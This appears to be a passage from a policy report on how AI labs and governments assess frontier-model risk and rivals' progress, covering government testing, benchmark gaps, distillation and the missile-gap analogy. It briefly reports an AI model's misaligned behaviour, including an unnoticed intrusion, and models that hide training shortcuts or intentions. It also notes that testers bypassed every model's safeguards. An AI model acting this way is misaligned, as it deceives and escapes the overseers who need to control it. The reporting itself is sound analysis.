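A lab knows even less about the danger of other labs' models, although the competitor clauses in the labs' safety rules depend on judging that danger. It normally has no access to a competitor's unreleased models, training records or unreported accidents. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour like Mythos 5's in other companies' models. An outside body with access to several labs' models can make such comparisons much more easily.

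Even invited reviewers may be shown little information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's argument using only the company's internal report. Such a review can find gaps in the argument but not incidents that the company missed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, now that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators much deeper access.

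### What government testers can learn

Governments can test AI models themselves rather than rely entirely on what labs tell them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In one test, specialists attack a model's safeguards and record how long it takes to find a general way around them. According to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way. Labs can run the same test on their own models, but AISI can also compare companies and has no product to sell.

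The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests American models and has also tested Chinese ones. OpenAI acknowledged in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* that in 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI had built the product and tested it before release, which suggests that a lab doesn't always know its own systems best.

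Access is the main weakness of this testing. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month, Kelly (2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, but the companies could still withhold later models.

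Testing before release can also come too late to inform a lab's decision to use a model internally. AISI told the prime minister that labs use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them, according to ai-monitor. If internal use is itself dangerous, as Anthropic's spokesperson suggested to Mills, the government has no evidence of its own when the lab makes that decision. The government may not hear of accidents either. After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to Britain's AI minister to ask what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

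Government testers also make mistakes. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests while it tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing about two months later with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. But the incident gave the government first-hand evidence of misaligned behaviour, which it could investigate without waiting for a lab to disclose it.

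### Misuse and loss of control

How much a government knows depends greatly on the kind of danger. Misuse risk is the chance that people will use an AI system to do harm, for example by building a weapon or attacking a computer network. Loss-of-control risk is the chance that the system will act against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Estimating misuse risk requires knowledge of weapons, attackers and defences, much of which governments hold in secret. Evidence about loss-of-control risk comes mostly from the model and its training.

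| Question | Who is usually better placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Would this answer help someone build a nuclear weapon? | Government | Its weapons scientists know which details are hard to obtain |
| Could the model break into a classified network? | Government | It controls the network and knows the defences |
| Are customers trying to misuse the model? | Lab | It can examine accounts and conversations |
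| Did training teach the model to hide its shortcuts? | Lab | It has the training records and earlier versions |
| Do models from several labs share a dangerous tendency? | Outside testers, including governments | Rival labs rarely see one another's unreleased models |

Judging the risk of misuse can require knowledge outside a lab's usual expertise, as in biology. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing new ones. Tests can show what the model knows, but deciding whether that knowledge removes the obstacle requires an understanding of how weapons programmes succeed and fail. Defence scientists and intelligence agencies may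 have secret evidence on this. In Britain, defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre work closely with AISI, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

Much of the important knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret by law. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) describes how Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The agency supplied indicators that distinguish worrying questions about weapons from ordinary ones, and Anthropic used them to build a filter. Anthropic could not have worked out the secret parts of that distinction by studying its own model.

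Accounts of the best-known cyber example differ. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes an anonymous US official. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had used Mythos to test highly secure government systems, and that it identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which declined to comment.

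The official's account is adequate evidence that such a test took place and found weaknesses. It doesn't establish the claims in some accounts that the NSA itself ran the test or that the model was Mythos 5. A lab could not have run this test alone, because the test required the government's permission and access to its systems. The NSA has since taken a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme and wants access to all AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration has refused to release key documents about the programme, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good its tests are.

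Private experts also understand cyber risks, however. More than 100 security experts and executives told the US government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. They can therefore judge how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do. The government's clearest advantage is knowing how well its own secret systems would withstand an attack.

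Whether the lab or the government has better evidence may therefore depend on the decision, even for the same model. A public release lets strangers use the model, so misuse is a large part of the risk, and an agency's secret knowledge could change the risk estimate considerably. If the lab keeps the model for its own research, far fewer people can misuse it, and loss of control is probably the larger part of the risk. The government depends heavily on the lab for evidence about loss of control, and at this stage it is least likely to have tested the model itself.

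Labs have little evidence about loss of control, and governments have even less. AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The day before the letter was dated, Burnham had called Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He pressed both men on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

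## What governments and labs know about rivals

Many people also assume that governments know more than labs about how close rivals are. Much of the public evidence on how close they are comes from testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the trained parameters. Chinese companies have released many of their best models this way, so testing them requires expertise and computing power but not espionage.

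### How evaluators measure a lead

In April 2026 the US testing body CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI tested the model and several American ones on the same nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

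CAISI then combined the scores with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students and exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). A model succeeds half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its capability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

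CAISI reports capability on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI converted the score into months by finding the American model that performed most like DeepSeek's. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way. American models gained roughly 460 points in those eight months, so 28 points is about half a month of progress.

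The choice of tasks matters much more. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old. The scores below, all from CAISI's tests, help explain the difference.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
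| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly unpublished) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

All three models solve nearly every problem on the mathematics test, so it hardly separates them. DeepSeek's model falls well behind on the two tests that its developers had little or no chance to see in advance, which suggests that they may have tuned it to familiar benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so its figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's.

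Still, the eight-month estimate averages very different gaps. The statistical model assumes that the same tasks are hard for all AI models, but DeepSeek's model scores higher than Opus 4.6 on the mathematics test and much lower on hacking. For a government worried about cyberattacks, the hacking score is more useful than the average.

### Why the estimates differ

Other tests from 2026 found smaller gaps, though many covered only cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months in the middle of the year, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February in cybersecurity.

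The research group Epoch AI calculated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general capability since January. In October, Epoch researcher Barry estimated the gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models.

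| Source and date | Model | Skills | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, from January | Best open-weight models | General | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
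| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |

These differences are large enough to change a decision. Suppose the true lead is normally distributed around the estimate, with a standard deviation of two months. A rival estimated to be eight months behind then has about a 16% chance of catching up during a six-month pause, while one estimated to be three months behind has about a 93% chance. In the starting example, the lab should pause if the chance is below 21%, so it would pause on the first estimate and go ahead on the second.

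Estimates of how far even a single model lags behind its rivals depend on the tasks tested. On short tests of particular hacking skills, UK AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to an American model released five months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which requires a long chain of steps, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that had not been the best of its time. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. But the longer test is more relevant if the danger is an AI that carries out whole attacks by itself.

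The effort testers put into getting good results can matter even more. In a study reported by The Decoder, researchers tested how long a hacking task AI models can complete, measured by the time it takes a human. One OpenAI model's limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process ten million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of two million. In the study, the best models' limit had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress, more than any estimate in the table. Testers can reduce this problem by giving every model the same budget, as CAISI does, but models may also need different instructions. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best from open-weight models and thinks it therefore slightly underestimated them.

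The date of a measurement matters because a gap measured at a model's release keeps growing until the lagging side releases a better model. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in April. If no Chinese lab had released a better model by June, the gap would have been ten months.

All these figures also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, not how long a rival will need to catch up. The two are equal only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did. If DeepSeek gained points at half the earlier American pace, it would need about 16 months to match GPT-5.5. UK AISI warns that it cannot predict from its estimate whether open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April.

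A gap of a few months can also be a very large gap in capability. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, with the strongest American models. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser's code, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

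The joint test does not express these results in months, and any such figure would be hard to defend. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison shows what the companies can build rather than what the public can use. The average also hides the fact that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is enough to worry the owner of a weakly defended network.

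*Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that governments should measure what Chinese systems can do rather than how far behind they are. This is sound advice for a government preparing its defences, and measuring absolute capability also helps to estimate the harm a rival could do. But a lab deciding whether to pause still needs to know how far behind its rivals are.

### What public tests miss

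Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for China's best. Amazon's Ergo is also open-weight, and Raschka puts it 177 days behind, so part of the gap may reflect open release more than nationality. Chinese labs may also have stronger models that they haven't released. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called it "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Anthropic and OpenAI do hold back stronger models, as Mills reported.

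The real lead is therefore the public gap, plus however far the leader's private models are ahead of its public ones, minus the same figure for the rival. Suppose the public gap is six months and the American lab has an unreleased model four months ahead of its best public one. If the Chinese lab's private model is one month ahead of its best public one, the real lead is nine months. If it is seven months ahead, the real lead is three months. The American lab knows its own figure, but a spy agency has the best chance of learning the Chinese lab's, so neither can calculate the lead alone.

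Computing power affects how the gap will change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A rival with much less computing power can still match a model from a few months ago, but may struggle to train the next one or to run many copies. But counting chips by country doesn't show who uses them or how much of their capacity goes into training.

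Governments and labs cannot learn a rival's intentions from test scores. In April 2026, two witnesses gave the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party different accounts of what China wants. Mahmood (2026) said China had grand ambitions to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Chan said Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI across industry, health care and government, and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

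Both could be right, since a country can aim to lead in useful applications without racing to superintelligence. But the difference matters for an American pause. If Chan is right, China may have little interest in the race that American labs think they are in. With its computing power, China could also change its mind, and benchmark scores might not show this until months later.

### What secret collection can add

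Intelligence agencies can look for what public tests miss. An intercepted message or a well-placed source might reveal an unreleased model, a secret data centre or an order from political leaders. Such evidence could be more useful to a lab than another round of benchmarks. But little is publicly known about how much of it the agencies have, and the best-known episode reflects poorly on them.

In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that appeared to rival leading American systems at a much lower cost. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. It infers that U.S. intelligence agencies had given no adequate warning, and argues that the signs were public. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek's ambitions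 since 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about the company's capabilities. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

The article blames the agencies' focus on traditional security threats, along with rules that made it hard for analysts to consult American companies. It also concedes that outsiders cannot know what the agencies learned in secret. The agencies may have understood DeepSeek's progress but failed to get officials' attention.

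Many leading AI developers were surprised too, so the episode doesn't show that labs knew better. But private companies had at least one clue. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for developers, according to Just Security. This suggested an effort to learn from American models but didn't show how well it would succeed.

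A House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026 provides weaker evidence. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials criticised the agencies for doing too little to protect American labs from Chinese spying. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". This tells us little about what the agencies know of China's progress, since an agency that fails to protect American secrets may still be good at stealing Chinese ones. But poor protection makes any estimate of the lead less reliable, because a rival could erase an eight-month lead overnight by stealing a finished model, possibly without the victim noticing.

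Testing of Chinese models by the US government was also slow at first. CNAS counted only three published assessments by June 2026, all weeks or months late, and described an "analytical vacuum" in American and allied policy. Later assessments were faster. CAISI dated its report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 took one week. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill introduced over the summer, would require annual reports on China's advanced AI and its supply chains, though the bill doesn't show that agencies lack this information.

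In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI. Their members had received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex. Classified evidence on the subject therefore exists, but the public cannot tell how good it is or whether it covers unreleased models.

According to the report's foreword, the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its main public evidence is an American lab's September finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. Five months isn't very different from six, and Barry's estimate the following month was slightly longer. The foreword does give good reason to think Chinese labs had largely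 caught up with April's jump in hacking ability. But Congress learned of this at least partly from a lab, which is the reverse of what the common premise would suggest.

### What labs learn about their rivals

Labs get some of their best evidence about rivals from their own customer records. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, and doing this on a large scale requires sending that model a great many requests. According to Fox News, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of them, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

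OpenAI made its own disclosure that month, describing multi-stage operations in which developers generated synthetic training data, cleaned it on a large scale and used it to shape a model's preferences. These details reveal a rival's methods, which benchmark scores cannot do. The requests can also reveal which skills a rival is trying to copy, but not how well the copying worked or what the rival has invented itself.

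David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation about a year earlier, when DeepSeek released R1. He said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. The US government made broader accusations in 2026, after the labs' disclosures. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House warning in April. In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that called distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop. Stan (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that the advisory named six companies and the American models each had targeted. Anthropic had named three when it published its figures seven months earlier. The agencies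 may have combined several labs' records, added secret evidence, or both.

The America First Policy Institute argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because their developers keep copying each new American model. If so, the American lead depends partly on whether labs release their models, since rivals can distil a released model within months but cannot send requests to one that a lab uses only internally. The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. A steady lag could also come from Chinese researchers learning from published papers, or from labs in both countries improving at similar rates.

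Technical staff can also learn a lot from what rivals publish. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark examines Moonshot's account of Kimi K3. Clark notes the model's very strong scores, but suspects that Moonshot tuned it to common benchmarks because it shows some brittleness. Clark also highlights a demonstration in which Kimi K3 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for chips. Clark takes this as an early sign that such models could help build their successors, but points out that Moonshot doesn't mention using the compiler in real training. Clark could form an opinion from the company's own claims, whereas the joint government test's sceptical view of Kimi K3's cyber skills came from running the model.

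Labs also learn about rivals by hiring their researchers, who may know which methods their old employer tried and roughly when its next model was due. Confidentiality agreements limit what these researchers can properly share, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. American labs probably learn much more this way about each other than about Chinese labs, because researchers move more easily between American labs.

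Labs have an interest in how others see the race. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Those measures would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. A company asking for them benefits most if Chinese labs seem close enough to be alarming but far enough behind for the policy to work. Anthropic's estimate fits that description, but it is also in line with government tests, and Anthropic says that such estimates are uncertain.

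A lab that wants to avoid a pause also has a reason to describe rivals as close, especially if its safety commitment ends when it loses its lead. Chinese labs also benefit from seeming close, because it attracts customers. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. Decision-makers should therefore give more weight to account records and repeatable tests than to a company's summary of the race. Officials have interests too. In June, according to Axios, David Sacks, by then a former adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months while the administration was arguing over how to release Anthropic's newest models.

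### Foreign rivals and competing labs at home

The claim that governments know more than labs about foreign rivals is plausible but only partly supported. Governments are probably better placed to learn about unreleased models, secret computing projects and political intentions, because only they can lawfully use spies and intercepts on a large scale. Nothing public shows how often they succeed. Government testers and private researchers both do good work assessing the abilities of released Chinese models, and the labs have comparable skills. The labs are better placed to see who is copying their own models. A lab deciding whether to pause should therefore ask an intelligence agency about hidden foreign projects, but it needs less help judging a model that anyone can download.

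The premise that the government knows more about rivals than labs do fails for competing American labs if "government" means the intelligence agencies. Nothing in the public record suggests that these agencies follow an American lab's progress better than its American competitors do. These competitors also matter more for many decisions, because they are usually closer in capability than any Chinese lab. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch AI's general index, and that Google was closer to the top with its newest model than at any time since February. If Anthropic had paused then, OpenAI would have been a more immediate competitor than DeepSeek.

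Labs can test one another's products once they go on sale, and they hire one another's staff, but they know much less about unreleased models. Government testing bodies can fill part of this gap. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, which a competitor normally cannot arrange. Mythos Preview scored highest on exploiting browser flaws, with 57% to GPT-5.5's 41%, while GPT-5.5 led on hacking challenges, 71% to 66%. A testing body with early access to every lab's models could know more about the domestic race than any lab. But it depends on the labs for that access, which often comes months after they start using a model internally.

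## Why the knowledge does not reach the other side

If a lab and an intelligence agency could share all their evidence, and each believed what it heard, it would matter much less which one made the decision. In the first payoff example, the expected payoff is 2 if the lab decides on its own evidence and 1.5 if the agency does, but 2.5 if either also has the other's evidence. In practice, much of the evidence is secret or hard to explain, and some comes from people with a reason to slant it. Even honest people who meet to discuss a decision often fail to combine what they know.

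### The cost of passing on knowledge

Businesses face a similar problem, which Jensen and Meckling (1992) analyse in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*. They call knowledge "general" if it is easy to transfer between people, as prices and quantities are, and "specific" if it is hard to transfer, as scientific expertise and familiarity with a particular machine are. A transfer counts only if the recipient understands the knowledge well enough to act on it, so selling someone a physics book does not by itself transfer the knowledge in it.

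By this definition, a lead measured in months is general knowledge, and so is a failure rate. An engineer's sense of which tasks a model will cheat on is specific knowledge. She picks it up without extra work while training the model, but an official might need months of similar work to acquire it. Summaries don't solve the problem. Jensen and Meckling use an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, in which a merchant needs to know which ship has room and where it is, so a figure for all the empty cargo space at sea is useless to him. Officials likewise can't use an average failure rate to work out when a model will fail.

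Jensen and Meckling argue that the difficulty of sharing knowledge depends on how hard it is to transfer the whole body of material, most of which nobody will ever use. In hindsight, the crucial fact often looks easy to share. Anthropic could have described its January intrusion to the government in a short email, but until August nobody had noticed the evidence among hundreds of millions of transcripts.

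An organisation can bring knowledge and decisions together by moving the knowledge to whoever decides, or by giving the right to decide to whoever has the knowledge. In AI, moving the knowledge is already hard because it is technical, and secrecy makes it harder.

An intelligence agency that discloses what it knows may reveal how it found out. Suppose it tells an American lab that a Chinese company has a hidden model seven months ahead of its public one. If the news gets back to China, the company can look for the leak, and the agency may lose its source. The agency therefore shares such evidence only with people who have a security clearance and a need to know.

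Many AI researchers would struggle to get a security clearance, because the United States generally grants clearances only to citizens. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are citizens, so the ineligible share must be smaller, but the ineligible researchers probably include people who could judge a rival's progress especially well.

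Security rules can also keep knowledge from people inside a lab. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon might release such technology to the person running it. According to Just Security, labs may have to keep Chinese nationals out of some of these tests. In June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, the company cut off its foreign employees' access to them for more than two weeks.

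Labs keep their training methods secret from competitors, but they may have to reveal those methods to explain why a model is dangerous. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that AI companies discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses, and that some companies used very restrictive nondisclosure agreements. Most of these reports date from 2024, so practices may have changed. The institute also says that the Pentagon has almost no insight into how companies train the models it uses.

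### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. They called this supposed lead the missile gap. In 1957 the Soviets tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By the 1960 election, John Kennedy was blaming the gap on President Eisenhower's administration, and newspapers were reporting that the Soviets had hundreds of launchers, as an official recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

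Eisenhower had secret photographs of Soviet territory taken by U-2 spy planes. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, he learned from these and other intelligence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was lying about his missiles. Eisenhower refused for security reasons to share the evidence with his political opponents. He tried to reassure the public instead, but people didn't believe him.

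The government also limited access among its own officials. *Proyecto Corona*, a collection of documents on early American spy satellites, lists memoranda from October 1960 about adding "billets", or places for people authorised to use this material. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed Kennedy in July 1960 on how the agencies' estimates differed, according to Military Wiki, but hearing that experts disagree is much less useful than seeing their evidence.

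The table shows how estimates of Soviet strength in mid-1961 changed. The figures come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Source | Soviet ICBM strength |
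|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | Up to 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | All agencies | 140–200 launchers |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| May 1961 | CIA | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | All agencies | 10–25 launchers |
| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 50 launchers |

Even the figure of 10–25 was somewhat high, according to the CIA history. The Soviets had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while they developed a better one.

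Secrecy alone does not explain why the public lacked an accurate count of Soviet missiles, because Eisenhower's intelligence agencies lacked one too. They shared their secret evidence with one another, consulted dozens of outside advisers and invited dissent, but their joint estimate in 1960 was still roughly ten times too high. American spy planes and satellites had not yet covered enough of the Soviet Union to rule out hidden missile sites, so the analysts did not treat the lack of evidence for missiles as proof that there were none.

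The intelligence agencies also resisted evidence that the Soviet missile force was smaller than they expected. In April 1960, a working group found only one operational Soviet ICBM site, according to the same official's recollections, released by the Department of Defense. The joint estimate had projected 35 missiles on launchers by the middle of that year. The agencies set up a permanent group to study the question, but had barely changed their forecast for 1961 by election day. According to Weapons and Warfare, new satellite photographs and documents from a Soviet informant in the summer of 1961 did not change the estimates immediately either, partly because they clashed so badly with expectations.

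Publishing the photographs in 1960 could have shown voters that nobody had found the missiles, which Eisenhower's reassurances could not do, but it could not have proved that there was no missile gap. An agency that looks for a hidden Chinese AI model today and finds nothing has the same difficulty as the analysts who studied those photographs. It has to judge how thorough its search was before it can tell a lab that no such model exists.

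### Moving people between labs and agencies

One way around these barriers is to move people between labs and agencies, because they bring expertise that nobody has written down. A lab employee with a clearance could study secret evidence about a rival and tell her colleagues how it affects their plans without revealing the source. An engineer on loan to an agency could explain what a worrying test result means. Both arrangements reveal less than full disclosure would, so each side can accept them more easily.

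The US government took steps towards both in 2026. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, testing models jointly and helping to vet staff. The deadline fell in early October, and little is public about their progress.

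Their stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and other attacks. A lab might learn from them who was trying to steal its models, but the memorandum includes no commitment to give it evidence of how close a rival is. Another part directs intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI. That part provides for sharing the findings with allies and partners, but doesn't mention labs. The channel is therefore weakest on rivals' progress, which is the subject a lab most needs an intelligence agency for.

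California law complicates vetting because it lets job applicants request copies of some background reports, and no employer wants to hand over an assessment of whether an applicant might be a spy. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and give the lab only a recommendation. This would help a lab hire safely, but vetting doesn't give anyone access to secret intelligence.

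Some companies probably already have staff with security clearances. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks, according to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026). That work presumably requires some cleared employees, but a clearance for one project doesn't give them access to files on Chinese labs. Anthropic was not among the seven because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Some communication could continue despite such a dispute, because NSPM-11 lets agencies make temporary exceptions for testing and sharing threat intelligence even when they are ending a company's contracts.

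Labs have also hired people with intelligence experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and has Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice the CIA's deputy director. These people know how agencies work and whom to call. But former officials don't normally keep their access to new intelligence, and the recent recruits work mainly on protecting the companies from spies.

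Technical experts can move in the other direction through Tech Force, a federal programme that has offered technologists temporary government jobs since 2025. NSPM-11 also ordered a reserve of outside AI experts for agencies to call on, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The government's action plan called for an information-sharing centre for AI, but a year later, in June 2026, CNAS was still urging the government to create it.

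Even so, labs have passed on at least one important piece of technical risk knowledge. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs thought they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it's unclear whether all of them did. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

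The NSA was unusually well equipped to understand that warning, because its job is making and breaking codes. It already had most of the relevant "specific knowledge," in Jensen and Meckling's term. A lab that suspects its model of hiding its intentions would find the evidence harder to explain, because few people at any agency have trained such a model.

### What a biased source can say credibly

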